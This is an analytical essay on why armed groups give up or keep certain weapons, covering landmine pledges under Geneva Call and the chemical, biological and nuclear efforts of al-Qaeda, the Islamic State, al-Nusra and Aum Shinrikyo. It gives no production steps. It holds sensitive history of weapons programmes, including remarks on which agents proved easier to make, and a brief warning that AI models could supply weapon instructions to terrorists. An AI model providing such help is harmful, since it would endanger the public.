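Most governments renounced anti-personnel mines in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Rebels lay mines too, but only states can join the treaty. In 2000, members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pushed for the treaty, founded the Swiss organisation Geneva Call to offer armed groups a parallel promise, the Deed of Commitment.

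### What a group signs

Groups that sign the text published by Geneva Call (2023) agree not to use, make, acquire, stockpile or pass on anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and to destroy those they have. The ban covers any device that the victim sets off, including homemade bombs and vehicle mines that a person's weight can trigger. Signatories may still bury a bomb and detonate it by hand when soldiers pass, so they keep some of a mine's military use.

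The leaders of a group that signs Geneva Call's deed must issue orders, train their fighters and punish those who disobey. They must also let Geneva Call and other independent organisations inspect any area where there may be mines. If a group breaks its word, Geneva Call may say so publicly, but the deed provides no other outside penalty. The Canton of Geneva keeps the signed document. Signing does not change the group's legal status. Signatories promise to encourage other armed groups to sign, but not to punish those that refuse.

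By 2017 at the latest, 49 armed movements had signed Geneva Call's deed renouncing landmines, and Geneva Call said they had "mainly respected" their commitments. It reported that more than 60 groups had signed at least one of its deeds by January 2019, but that figure includes groups that signed only on other subjects, such as the protection of children. Mines are no longer the organisation's main concern. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists contact with 186 groups that year and 15 new written commitments, on themes that include famine, humanitarian access and the environment, but not mines.

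Rebel signatories had destroyed more than 16,000 stockpiled mines by November 2008, according to Geneva Call (2008), and several tens of thousands by the time of the count of 49 groups. Governments have destroyed over 55 million under the treaty, and Geneva Call conceded that the rebels' numbers were generally not high by comparison.

Monitoring is uneven. In a progress report on the years 2000 to 2007, Geneva Call (2023) found that 29 signatories, nearly all of them at the time, had cooperated with monitoring. Only 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban, such as issuing orders or training fighters, as the deed requires, so at least nine had not. In 2025 Geneva Call carried out nine full reviews of commitments of all kinds and held eight compliance sessions with armed groups. The sessions were confidential, which probably makes groups more candid but prevents outsiders from judging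 the results.

### Two promises that seem to have held

The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara from Morocco, provides the most tangible evidence. In January 2019 it destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines, bringing its total to 20,493, more than all signatories combined had destroyed by 2008. A group that only wanted good publicity could have signed and kept its mines.

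Polisario gave up less than it seems, because it had observed a ceasefire with Morocco since 1991 and was not using the mines it destroyed. But the ceasefire collapsed in November 2020, less than two years after the last mines were gone. ICBL-CMC's annual survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), lists 13 countries where armed groups laid mines between mid-2024 and October 2025, and Western Sahara is not among the places it names. Few outsiders can observe that front, so the survey may have missed some use. Even so, Polisario appears to have kept its promise after the ceasefire ended.

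The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) signed in harder conditions, renouncing mines in 2001 in the middle of a civil war that lasted until 2005. Its leaders became the government of an independent South Sudan in 2011 and joined the Mine Ban Treaty within about five months, according to Geneva Call's *South Sudan*. This suggests that they had not signed only to impress foreigners, since they might then have lost interest in the ban once they had their state. However, joining the treaty does not show how the SPLM/A's fighters behaved between 2001 and 2005, and Geneva Call has an interest in presenting its early signatories as successes.

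### Accusations and inspectors

In 2000, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist army in the southern Philippines, signed a pledge to renounce landmines. The Philippine army later accused it of laying mines, and Geneva Call sent a team to investigate in 2009. Armies have a motive to accuse their enemies of breaking such pledges, and it is seldom clear who laid a buried mine. Mines found in a signatory's territory therefore justify an inspection but do not prove that the group broke its pledge.

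Some rebels want inspectors so that they can disprove false allegations. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined to sign a pledge to renounce landmines because the government would not admit verification missions, and it feared it could not defend itself without them. *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* (Konaev and Fazal, 2018) reports similar situations in Chechnya and Turkey. It points out that when a government keeps monitors out, rebels can claim credit for good behaviour that nobody can check. The Chapitos' fentanyl ban was similarly impossible to check.

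Konaev and Fazal find very high compliance among signatories, which share details of their arsenals, destroy stocks and report possible violations. Much of that evidence comes from the groups themselves. The evidence is also likely to be best where inspectors can travel, and a group that intends to cheat has less reason to invite them.

### Why rebels sign

Rebels who want their own state need other states to recognise it, so they have a reason to behave like a government. Fazal (2017), in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*, argues that such secessionist groups are especially likely to follow the laws of war. Hyeran Jo argues more broadly in *Compliant Rebels* (2015) that the rebels most likely to comply are those seeking legitimacy at home or abroad. Jessica Stanton, in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016), also links restraint towards civilians to a group's need for support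 from a broad public or from foreign governments. Jo's and Stanton's books deal mainly with how groups treat people, but the same reasoning applies to which weapons they use.

Wanting recognition is not enough by itself to make a rebel group renounce mines. Konaev and Fazal found that strong secessionist groups were almost 60% more likely to sign the mine deed than weak ones. Mines are cheap and simple, and they let a small force hold ground against a larger one. A group with a sizeable army and money for better weapons can do without them.

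Signing almost certainly won't bring recognition, as Konaev and Fazal warn, but it can bring money. Geneva Call belongs to a network that helps direct funds to mine clearance and the care of victims. Those funds matter in places like Iraqi Kurdistan, which has at least one landmine for every inhabitant. Clearance gives a group that governs such land usable farms and roads, and laying new mines would undo that work.

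Mines also hurt the people a group claims to defend. Of the casualties Landmine Monitor recorded in 2024 whose civilian or military status was known, 90% were civilians, and almost half of the civilians whose age was known were children. Geneva Call's president said that the SPLM/A's leaders had worried about what mines did to their own people. Humanitarian Law & Policy's *Protecting the innocent, the land and the body* (2023) argues that traditional norms could also restrain mine use among groups with little incentive to obey international law. It proposes a way to persuade groups but does not show that custom has already made many of them stop.

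A rebel group's promise to give up mines also seems to influence the government it is fighting. A 2018 statistical study by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch and three colleagues, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, found that governments that had used mines before were less likely to join the treaty, but that this reluctance disappeared where the rebels they were fighting had already signed the deed. Sudan fits the pattern, since its government ratified the treaty in 2003, two years after the SPLM/A's promise. There is less evidence that governments influence rebels in the same way. Only the number of troops a rebel group had clearly predicted whether it would sign.

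### Groups that kept their mines

A government's membership of the treaty doesn't bind rebels in its country. Ten of the 13 countries on Landmine Monitor's list belonged to the treaty. That is 77%, close to the 84% of all countries that were members at the time.

Colombia is one of the ten. Its armed groups, including the National Liberation Army (ELN) guerrillas and breakaway factions of the former FARC, still make improvised mines. Tarazona Ramírez (2026), in *Minas antipersonales*, reports that explosive devices laid over decades restrict how people move and work in 733 municipalities, or 66% of the total. Geneva Call cannot ask the guerrillas to stop, because Colombian law forbids it to deal with them directly and the government has not granted an exemption. So when a Colombian group has not signed, that does not always mean it refused. But Geneva Call found that groups taking or defending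 territory in 2025 had become less receptive to talk of humanitarian law, and mine accidents rose that year.

Rebels in Myanmar lay landmines even though they live among villagers who walk the same paths, which counts against expecting rebels to spare their own supporters. Both the resistance forces that formed after the 2021 coup and the ethnic armies that have fought the state for much longer lay mines, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. The army has laid them every year since at least 1999. Casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, and 86% of the victims were civilians, but the figures do not separate the army's mines from the rebels'.

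The treaty did cut off one source of supply. Few armed groups can now get factory-made mines, because most production and trade has ended, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019). Most make their own from local materials instead, as Mexican cartels now do. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Total casualties from mines and other leftover explosives rose from 6,279 in 2024 to at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

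### Whether signatories gave up anything useful

Many signatories probably gave up little. The deed refers to the "limited military utility" of mines, though many weak groups find them indispensable. The groups most likely to sign were the large ones, which had the least need of mines. The Tigers may have stopped using chlorine for a similar reason, once they had artillery.

The study by Gleditsch and colleagues suggests the opposite. Governments that joined the treaty laid fewer mines than others. But countries that did not use mines were more likely to join, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference vanished, so joining itself had no effect. Among rebel groups, a simple comparison showed no difference between signatories and others, but signatories were less likely to use mines once the researchers allowed for the features that led groups to sign. This implies that the groups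 that signed were otherwise more inclined to lay mines than the rest, so keeping the promise required restraint.

That seems inconsistent with the finding that large groups, which have less use for mines, were the most eager to sign. Corrections of this kind also depend heavily on their assumptions, and few rebel groups have signed. Most likely, the signatories gave up a weapon that was somewhat useful to them but replaceable. The SPLM/A probably gave up more than Polisario, because it was still fighting.

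Harm to supporters seems to deter a group mainly when it can manage without the weapon. Rebels in Myanmar and Colombia have as much reason as the SPLM/A had to worry about injuring villagers, but they also have a stronger enemy to keep out. A mine protects a camp as soon as it is laid, while the injuries come one at a time, sometimes years later, and villagers may not know who laid the mine. Supporters can more easily hold a group responsible for a weapon that harms many of them at once and was clearly used by that group. Even then, a group that expects to be destroyed without the weapon may still use it.

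Governments have recently shown that such a promise can fail when the threat grows. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine declared its membership suspended that July, although the treaty does not allow this. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving and said that far more efficient weapons were available, but Latvia gave notice 17 months later.

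## Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and al-Nusra

If supporters turn most readily against weapons that harm many of them at once, a group that depends on its supporters should be much warier of poison gas than of landmines. Three related jihadist organisations, all fighting to impose their own version of Islamic rule, allow a comparison. Al-Qaeda's central leaders sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for years but never managed an attack with one. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. After becoming the Islamic State, it used chlorine and mustard gas dozens of times. Al-Nusra, which veterans of the Iraqi branch founded in Syria in 2011, could also get chlorine, but nobody has shown that it used any.

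### What al-Qaeda's leaders wanted

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader until his death in 2011, declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. According to Dass's *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, his public reasons shifted from self-defence to deterrence to revenge. In May 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling permitting the use of these weapons against Americans in retaliation for Muslim deaths.

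Dass divides al-Qaeda's work into three programmes. Bin Laden oversaw attempts to buy nuclear material, which began in 1993 or 1994. His deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, a doctor, oversaw research on anthrax from 1999. In the third programme, several camps in Afghanistan experimented with crude poisons on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The best-known camp took four or five trainees at a time. The camps' commanders chose what to work on, but needed the top leaders' approval before an attack.

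Accounts differ on what al-Qaeda obtained. Bin Laden's agents negotiated to buy uranium for $1.5 million. Dass says nobody knows how the deal ended, but Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that al-Qaeda paid the money and that tests found the uranium genuine. A Pakistani nuclear scientist who met bin Laden said that al-Qaeda's material could not produce a nuclear explosion. Accounts also differ on whether the anthrax team ever had a dangerous strain, but the team had not made a weapon when American forces invaded Afghanistan in October 2001.

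Al-Qaeda's leaders disagreed about whether to use chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Abu Khabab, who ran the best-known poison camp, supported chemical weapons but considered nuclear and biological ones a waste of time. The strategist Abu Musab al-Suri firmly supported weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden, and to some extent Zawahiri, wanted to own them but were more cautious about using them.

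Public statements are a poor guide to these debates. Aimen Dean, a member of the programme who became an agent for British intelligence, said that al-Qaeda deliberately spread a rumour that it had several nuclear warheads. The Tamil Tigers had spread similar rumours about their own arsenal in 1987. The responses of al-Qaeda's leaders to plans that people brought them are better evidence.

### Plans that reached the leadership

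In 2003 al-Qaeda's Saudi branch planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway and asked Zawahiri for approval. After consulting the group's ruling council, he called off the attack at the last minute, saying they had "something better in mind".

*Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* (Chris Quillen, Jamestown Foundation, 2007) gives the usual interpretation, that Zawahiri reportedly thought the attack was not an adequate sequel to September 11. If so, he cancelled it to hold out for a worse attack, not out of restraint. Quillen takes the story from a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, and Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, says only that Zawahiri "allegedly" cancelled the plot. "Something better" could also have been a face-saving way to drop a plan that worried the council.

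The leadership's response to a similar plan in 2004 makes that less likely. A cell in Bahrain prepared to use the same kind of device. According to Dass, the central leadership provided money and gave final approval, and Bahraini security services stopped the plot with American help. Leaders who objected to poison gas in principle would not have approved the plot, and leaders whose main fear was Muslim opinion would probably have been especially reluctant to approve an attack in a Muslim country, although the intended victims may have been foreigners.

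José Padilla, an American recruit, proposed a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Dass reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who ran al-Qaeda's operations, rejected the idea as "a little too complicated". Harmouch, by contrast, writes that al-Qaeda gave Padilla the task of building one. In both accounts, nobody seems to have objected to using radioactive material.

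Al-Qaeda came closest to self-restraint in choosing its targets for September 11. Mohammed told an interviewer that the planners had first considered nuclear facilities but decided against them "for fear it would go out of control". James Robertson cites this in a 2011 student essay for E-International Relations as evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders set limits on destruction. But The Guardian's headline on the interview was "We left out nuclear targets, for now", which suggests that they had only postponed such an attack.

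### Muslim opinion, Pakistan or the CIA

One argument is that al-Qaeda's constituency restrains it, because the group needs money, recruits and shelter from Muslims who may dislike its methods. Dass quotes the journalist Peter Bergen, who wrote that bin Laden was wary of using these weapons because of how it would look to the media and to ordinary Muslims, not on moral grounds. Robertson points out that much of bin Laden's "Letter to America" was really an attempt to justify the September 11 attacks to Muslims. Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of the Iraqi branch, asking him to be less brutal towards Shia Muslims. Chapman notes that Zawahiri's arguments were practical rather than religious.

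This shows that the leaders cared about their reputation, but most of it concerns violence in general. Only the remark about bin Laden's wariness deals directly with these weapons, and it is Bergen's judgement, not a record of a decision. Quillen rejected the whole argument because al-Qaeda had already shown that it would kill indiscriminately on a massive scale without fear of losing its followers.

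Quillen suggests that the leaders may instead have feared losing their refuge in the tribal areas of Pakistan, since a major chemical or biological attack on the West could have led to an American invasion. But Quillen accepts that another major attack on the United States with conventional weapons could have had the same result. This fear would therefore explain a lull in major attacks better than it explains a particular reluctance to use chemical or biological weapons.

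Harmouch argues that none of this was decisive. In her account, al-Qaeda had the ambition, intent and even technical ability, but failed because the United States and its allies dismantled its laboratories, disrupted its plots and killed its specialists. She quotes Michael Morell, former acting director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who gave most of the credit for the absence of attacks on American soil to the American government, particularly its intelligence agencies. If Harmouch is right, others stopped al-Qaeda, and its record gives no reason to expect restraint.

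Her evidence that the intent survives comes mainly from al-Qaeda's own publications:

- In September 2022 al-Qaeda released a book by Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a deputy of Zawahiri who had died in 2020. He urged jihadists to acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and said that al-Qaeda wanted tactical nuclear weapons to use on American soil.
- In June 2023 Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, added a chapter on these weapons to a revised edition of his own book.
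- In July 2023 Saif al-Adel, now al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote that only possession of such weapons could deter America, Europe and Russia, and that their use would depend on what the enemy did. He also recommended poisoning wells and food supplies.
- In June 2025 al-Qosi promised an attack on the United States that would surpass September 11, but did not say that it would involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

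The statements are good evidence that senior members still want these weapons and have not adopted a rule against them. They are much weaker evidence of a working programme. Al-Masri's boast of "significant strides" in nuclear research deserves the same suspicion as the rumour about the warheads. Harmouch heads a consultancy that advises governments on terrorism, and Morell was judging his own agency's work, so both have a reason to favour the explanation that credits intelligence work.

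Quillen had already objected to disruption alone as an explanation. After September 11, al-Qaeda carried out or inspired devastating conventional attacks in ten countries, including Spain, Britain and Indonesia, while the same agencies were hunting it. The most likely answer is that bombs need fewer specialists and less equipment than anthrax, so al-Qaeda could keep using them under pressure. If so, lack of skill explains much of what Harmouch credits to the agencies. Harmouch acknowledges that the anthrax project had not produced a usable agent before the invasion. Dass puts most weight on the shortage of skills and materials.

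Harmouch also argues that the pressure has eased since American forces left Afghanistan in 2021. If pressure was the main obstacle, attempts should become more common. START's database records no chemical or biological attack outside Ukraine and Russia from 2021 to the end of 2024. Al-Qaeda may be preparing something in secret, and Harmouch notes that American intelligence agencies see less of Afghanistan than they used to. But her recent examples do not show a central programme. One is a uranium shipment that British authorities intercepted in 2022 and did not formally link to any group, and the others concern individuals.

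The lack of skill matters more now because AI models could help make up for it. Harmouch warns that they can provide instructions for making such weapons, and reports that al-Qaeda's publications have discussed exploiting AI, though she doesn't know how far the group has done so. Nothing in the plans that reached al-Qaeda's leaders suggests that they would refuse a weapon because it had become easy to make.

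### Chlorine bombs in Iraq

Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch had fewer doubts about using chemicals. Zarqawi had trained with Abu Khabab and ran his own poison experiments from 1999. After his death in 2006, the group added chlorine to at least 19 vehicle bombs between October 2006 and June 2007, according to Chapman. Most of the attacks were in Anbar, a largely Sunni province in western Iraq where the group had its strongest support.

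Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical weapons, explains in Arms Control Law's *Chlorine* (2014) that the group's harsh religious rule and extreme violence had turned Sunni tribal leaders against it. Early in 2007 they united and began cooperating with American-led forces, a movement known as the Anbar Awakening. The chlorine bombs were partly a punishment for this. The second part of *Chlorine* reports that many people needed treatment for exposure to the gas, but that all the deaths came from the explosions. Zanders thinks the group used chlorine to make itself more feared and so subdue the population.

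Iraqis' reactions to the gas are hard to separate from their reactions to everything else the group did. On 23 March 2007 police in Ramadi stopped a truck carrying two tons of explosives and 5,000 gallons of chlorine, according to *Chlorine Gas, Child-Borne Bombs Show Enemy's Barbarity*, a report by the American military's media service, DVIDS. Five days later two chlorine trucks exploded outside a military centre in Fallujah and injured 57 Iraqis and 14 American soldiers. The American general Michael Barbero reminded reporters that Saddam Hussein had been the last person to gas Iraqis. Many Iraqis may well have made the same comparison, but Barbero had an obvious reason to encourage it.

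The tribes were already turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq when most of the chlorine bombs exploded, so the gas was at least as much a response to losing support as a cause of it. This fits poorly with the theory that supporters restrain armed groups. A group may hold back while it still hopes to keep its supporters, but once they have changed sides it no longer has that reason and may target them.

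There are four plausible reasons why the bombings stopped in mid-2007, and none of them is that the group developed a moral objection to chlorine. American forces arrested a "key leader", according to *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017). The group was losing control of Anbar. Adding chlorine did not make its bombs any deadlier. The Iraqi government also appears to have suspended chlorine shipments, which the group had been hijacking. The resulting shortage of chlorine for drinking water may have contributed to a cholera epidemic that infected about 7,000 people later that year.

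The group's interest in chemical weapons revived as it regained strength. In June 2013 Iraqi forces arrested five members who had set up three makeshift laboratories and reportedly planned to make chemical agents.

### The Islamic State's attacks and how many there were

In June 2014 the group captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and declared a caliphate, a state that claims authority over all Muslims. Its first recorded chemical attack as the Islamic State came the next month. For a year it used mainly chlorine and other industrial chemicals. In July 2015 it began using mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. It had gained laboratories, chemicals and trained people by capturing Mosul. Suleiman al-Afari, a scientist at Iraq's industry ministry who later ran the chemical programme, said he accepted the work because he was afraid of losing his job.

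The number of attacks depends on who counted:

| Attacks | Where and when | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 13, plus 35 unconfirmed | Iraq, 2014 to 2017 | United Nations investigators (UN News) |
| 37 | Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2017 | Academic researchers, cited by Asal and colleagues |
| 52 | Iraq and Syria, to November 2016 | IHS Conflict Monitor (Los Angeles Times) |
| 71 | Iraq and Syria, July 2014 to June 2017 | IHS Conflict Monitor (Chapman) |
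| 76 | Iraq and Syria, to October 2017 | IHS Conflict Monitor (Strack) |

IHS Conflict Monitor, a commercial service that Strack led, collected reports from local news and social media, and Strack says many of them were not independently confirmed. The researchers who counted 37 compared three sets of incidents and found that some reports had been false, retracted or based on dubious evidence, so 71 probably includes events that never happened. They also thought that many real attacks had gone unreported, especially small uses of chlorine during the defence of Mosul, so 37 probably leaves some out.

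The IHS total also grew as its researchers added incidents. Los Angeles Times (2017) gave the earlier figure of 52. Strack found no attacks between the loss of Mosul in mid-2017 and October, so the rise from 71 to 76 probably came from adding older incidents.

The UN figures cover only Iraq. The 13 confirmed and 35 unconfirmed attacks add up to 48, the same number that Dass gives for Iraq within the IHS total of 76. This may be a coincidence, or the investigators may have started with much the same list and confirmed only about a quarter of it. Even 13 attacks by the Islamic State would be far more than the one well-supported chlorine attack by the Tamil Tigers.

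### Who ordered the attacks

The Islamic State filmed beheadings and boasted about its drones, but its propaganda hardly mentioned its chemical attacks. Dass therefore suggests that the leadership may not have fully supported the programme, which could have been the pet project of a few members.

Documents have since made that unlikely. UN investigators told a meeting in New York in June 2023 that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had authorised the use of chemical weapons and approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them (UN News, *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*). He personally ordered the attack of March 2016 on Taza Khurmatu, a Shia Turkmen town south of Kirkuk, to cause as many casualties as possible. At least 27 of the 42 projectiles contained mustard gas. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. The investigators,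 known as UNITAD, add in their factsheet *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* that the authorities may have stopped four attempts to use chemical weapons in Baghdad that summer.

Investigators in Syria found a similar chain of command. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the international ban, concluded that the Islamic State had fired mustard gas into the town of Marea on 1 September 2015 while trying to capture it (OPCW (2024)). Its investigators reviewed 20,492 files and found that a committee directly under al-Baghdadi had approved money for raw materials. They did not find the order for the attack, but concluded that it would have come from the group's highest leadership, according to a summary by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2024).

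Chapman suggests that the Islamic State left its use of chemical weapons out of its propaganda to avoid offending potential recruits, because many Syrians associated the weapons with the government of Bashar al-Assad, and the group's own magazines had condemned his use of them. If so, concern for supporters led the group to conceal its use of the weapons but did not prevent it. Fear of losing supporters is a weak restraint on an armed group that can use a weapon without admitting it.

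The campaign ended because the group lost the means to continue. American forces captured al-Afari in February 2016, and the information he gave led to air strikes on the programme. The last recorded attack in Syria was in January 2017, and the attacks in Iraq stopped once the group lost Mosul, where it made the gas. Strack adds that small drones carrying bombs had begun to frighten enemy troops just as well, and were cheaper and easier to use. Tamil Tiger commanders may also have lost interest in chlorine once they had better weapons, but the Islamic State kept using gas for as long as it held Mosul.

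### Al-Nusra and the same war

Al-Nusra is the best comparison because it came from the same organisation as the Islamic State. In 2011 the Iraqi branch, then called the Islamic State of Iraq, sent some long-standing members to Syria to found a new branch. The two groups quarrelled over who was in charge, and in 2013 al-Nusra sided with al-Qaeda.

Chapman argues that both groups could have carried out basic chemical attacks. Al-Nusra captured a chlorine plant near Aleppo in December 2012 and reportedly took 200 tonnes of chlorine. That figure comes from the Syrian government's ambassador to the United Nations, who had a strong motive to blame rebels for chemical attacks. But chlorine was common anyway, because waterworks use it for sanitation. Both groups also controlled territory where they could work without much interference.

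Nobody has proved that al-Nusra used chemical weapons. In 2013 Turkish police reportedly caught some of its members with sarin, a nerve agent, but the Turkish government later said the substance was antifreeze. The Syrian government blamed al-Nusra for an attack on the town of Talmenes in April 2014, but international investigators found the Syrian government responsible. Al-Nusra may have carried out chemical attacks that were never traced to it, but nobody has documented a pattern of chemical attacks like the Islamic State's.

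After the Syrian government killed civilians with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, al-Nusra had a strong motive for revenge and an easy excuse to use chemical weapons. It announced an "eye for an eye" campaign, executed hostages and bombed government targets, but apparently used no chemicals. The Islamic State, by contrast, was planning chemical attacks in 2013 and used chlorine in 2014 before the Syrian government had used chemical weapons against it.

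Chapman attributes the difference to strategy. Al-Nusra wanted to win over Syrians gradually, while the Islamic State wanted its caliphate immediately and relied on fear to get it. Al-Nusra fought alongside other rebels, ran services in the towns it controlled and gained a reputation for relatively honest administration. When the United States designated it a terrorist organisation in 2012, it rallied popular support against the decision. Zawahiri reportedly told its leader, Abu Mohammad al-Jolani, to stop planning attacks on the West and to integrate more closely with the opposition. Using gas could have alienated the other rebels and given foreign powers a reason to intervene.

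Neither group publicly explained its decisions about chemical weapons, so this is an inference from what each stood to gain. No order or testimony shows al-Jolani rejecting chlorine. He may have had no use for it, because chlorine bombs kill barely more people than ordinary ones, and al-Nusra was already winning battles with conventional weapons.

### Leadership, ideology, territory or allies

Religious ideology explains little of the contrast. Both groups could have relied on al-Fahd's ruling, and al-Qaeda's leaders had published similar arguments. But their beliefs about strategy differed. The Islamic State was more willing to declare other Sunnis heretics and kill them, so there were fewer people whose disapproval could restrain it.

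Territory explains when groups could work on these weapons. The Islamic State made mustard gas while it held Mosul and stopped when it lost the city, and al-Qaeda's anthrax work collapsed when it lost its refuge in Afghanistan. But territory can't explain why al-Nusra held back from chlorine, since it also controlled towns and waterworks.

Leadership clearly mattered in the Islamic State, where al-Baghdadi approved and rewarded chemical attacks, and the group's interest in chemical weapons went back to Zarqawi. But leaders' attitudes to such weapons are a poor guide to al-Nusra's behaviour. Al-Nusra answered to Zawahiri, who had run al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, and al-Jolani had come from the Iraqi organisation that had bombed Anbar with chlorine. They differed from al-Baghdadi in their plan for winning, which depended on other people's cooperation.

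Local alliances therefore explain the contrast best. Al-Nusra needed rebels who were denouncing Assad for gassing Syrians, while the Islamic State treated the same rebels as subjects or enemies. The chlorine attacks in Anbar also fit this explanation, because they multiplied as the local alliance collapsed. Asal and colleagues found that insurgents with more allies were more likely to pursue chemical weapons, which seems to contradict it. But the allies in their theory are other armed groups that pass on skills and justifications, whereas al-Nusra's allies had made the use of gas their chief accusation against Assad. The effect of an alliance probably depends on what the allies think of the weapon.

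Two groups in one war cannot prove this, and the effect of alliances is hard to separate from that of the strategy that made them necessary. Chapman doubted that al-Nusra's restraint would last. He thought it might drop the pretence of cooperation if it came to dominate the opposition, or turn to gas if it became desperate. It did come to dominate, and in December 2024 Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the coalition that al-Nusra had formed and led, overthrew Assad. START's database records no chemical attack in Syria from 2021 to 2024. However, the group was winning and hoped to govern the country and gain foreign recognition, so it had even less reason to use gas.

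Those conditions apply less to attacks abroad. Chapman notes that if al-Nusra or al-Qaeda turned to attacks in the West, they would have less need to convince local Sunnis that their cause was righteous. He thought their cells abroad were unlikely to use chemical weapons without experience or direction, but that is a limit on their skill rather than a sign of restraint. A commander can supply directions by phone, as one from the Islamic State did in the Sydney plot of 2017. In 2018, German police stopped a plot in Cologne by a man who had already made ricin after receiving instructions from Islamic State contacts.

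## Aum Shinrikyo and lone attackers

Al-Nusra probably held back from using gas because it needed the goodwill of other rebels. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, needed little goodwill from anyone but its own members. A lone attacker needs even less, and has no leader who could forbid an attack.

### How a yoga group came to make nerve gas

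Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces how its beliefs changed. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable but that members would survive it, and finally that the cult should hasten it. Most armed groups have to live with public anger after an attack, but a group that expects the world to end soon and only its own members to survive has much less to fear from that anger.

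The violence began after a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in late 1988 and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year cult members killed the victim's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed the cult's crimes. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier, and that members could hardly leave once they were implicated.

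In 1990 the cult sought public support in Japan's parliamentary elections, spending millions of dollars but winning only a token number of votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, they released it in Tokyo to punish voters for rejecting Aum. Over the following year Asahara increasingly taught his followers to cut their ties with society.

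The cult also did not need outsiders' money. It had about $1 billion in assets, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Much of this came from its followers and its own businesses.

Aum cared a little about its public image. Shortly before the subway attack, members helped to firebomb their own Tokyo headquarters to win sympathy. Four days after the attack, Asahara claimed that somebody had sprayed him and hundreds of his disciples with poison gas. The Islamic State also hid its use of gas. Concern for reputation led both groups to lie, but it didn't stop them from using gas.

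### Years of failure

In 1990 cult members spread what they thought was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, including members who had accidentally exposed themselves, and the police did not notice. In 1993 the cult released anthrax bacteria from one of its buildings in Tokyo. About 100 people complained of fumes. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The cult had only a harmless vaccine strain, and no human seems to have caught anthrax.

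Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than almost any other group that has tried to make biological weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded from the programme's failure that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had alleged.

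The fullest later study, by the Washington think tank CNAS (2011), drew on interviews and correspondence with former Aum leaders. Its lead researcher, the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, stressed that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas trained chemists can more easily follow written instructions (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek is more cautious about general lessons because Aum also skipped basic steps and had a short attention span, and a more patient group might do better.

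Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. He seems to have had no moral objection to biological weapons, only doubts about whether they worked. He had already told cult leaders in 1993 to develop sarin, and members composed songs in praise of it.

*Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), a thesis comparing Aum with the Islamic State, uses the terrorism scholar James Forest's distinction between practical and strategic constraints. Practical constraints are the difficulty and cost of making a weapon, while strategic constraints affect whether a group's leaders want it at all. Aum ran into practical constraints for five years, but strategic constraints seem never to have held it back. Bleek likewise finds that moral inhibitions played little role as the cult moved from strangling one dissident to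 attacking whole cities.

Fear of the police did stop the weapons work once. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three cult leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It revived the biological programme only in 1992. This pause is the best evidence that anything outside the cult could restrain it. Japanese experts told the Senate investigators that the authorities' later failure to investigate had given the cult a delusion of invincibility.

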